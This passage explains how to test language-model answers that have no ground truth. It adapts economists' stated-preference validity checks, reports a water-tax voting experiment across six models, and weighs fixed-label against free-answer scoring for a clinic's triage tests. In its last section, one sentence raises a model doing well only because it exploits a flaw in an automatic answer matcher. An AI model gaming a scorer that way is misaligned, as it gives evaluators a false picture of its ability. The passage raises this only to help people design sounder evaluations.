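The clinic can't ask doctors to mark the answers to a question that has no correct answer, such as which of two patients should get the last appointment. Economists have the same problem with *stated-preference* surveys, which ask people what they would pay for things that nobody sells, such as clean rivers. There is no true price to compare with the answers.

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies these economists' methods to language models. Two kinds of evidence matter most here. *Theoretical validity* means that answers change in the right direction when they should and otherwise stay the same. *Convergent validity* means that different ways of measuring the same thing agree.

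In one experiment, six models advised a household on whether to vote for a policy that would improve water quality in exchange for a yearly tax. The tax, the household's income, the region and the size of the improvement varied across 16,200 votes. A sensible adviser should support the policy less often as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even at $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000. At that price, support fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

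The researchers also asked the four older models for the highest tax the household should accept. Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, even though it had always voted yes at $3,000 when the household's income was lower. The two formats can't both be measuring the value Haiku puts on clean water. Letting Haiku reason before naming a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8, so the free format wasn't a reliable standard either.

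The clinic can apply the same reasoning to its appointment. If one patient's wait grows from one hour to six, the model shouldn't become less likely to choose that patient. The order of the two names shouldn't affect its choice, and its forced choice should match the advice it writes freely. Passing these tests would make it more reasonable to say that the model has a preference.

But passing doesn't show that the preference is a good one. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every test of theoretical validity that the researchers could score, yet their values for the water improvements were about four and six times those people gave in the original survey. The human figures aren't a ground truth, so this gap doesn't prove the models wrong. Alexander and Kling conclude that such answers are coherent, "not that they are correct". A model could also pass by applying a simple rule, such as a fixed share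 of income, or because its training data included what economists expect.

Agreement between two methods is weak evidence if they share a source of error. Alexander and Kling got similar results from two ways of calculating value, but both calculations used the same votes, so a bias towards "yes" would have affected both. Similarly, a forced choice and a free answer could agree because the question favours one patient. Disagreement is easier to interpret because it means at least one method is not measuring what the evaluator wants, though it doesn't show which.

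### Fixed answers, free answers or both

Fixed wording suits the clinic's sorting software, which will use the same three labels in practice. It also suits tests that will be repeated for years, because a short program always gives the same reply the same score. For simulated surveys, the results from Ahnert and colleagues suggest that restricted options work at least about as well as free text and take far less computation.

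Free answers scored by a matcher are better for testing whether a model knows something that users will ask about without offering options. A matcher needs a question with one right answer or a short list of them. Advice on treating a burn can be good in many ways, so it needs a judge with a checklist. If the task is to produce an object with a certain property, such as a network with a loop, a program can often check the property directly, which is easier than comparing the object with a reference.

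Using both methods makes sense when the format is new, when patients' safety depends on the result, or when the test is about a model's opinions. Chandak and colleagues also suggest reporting multiple-choice scores beside matched ones, since a model that does well only with the matcher may be exploiting a flaw in it. To avoid running everything twice, the clinic could use fixed labels for all its test messages and free answers for a random 200, with doctors reading the cases where the two disagree.
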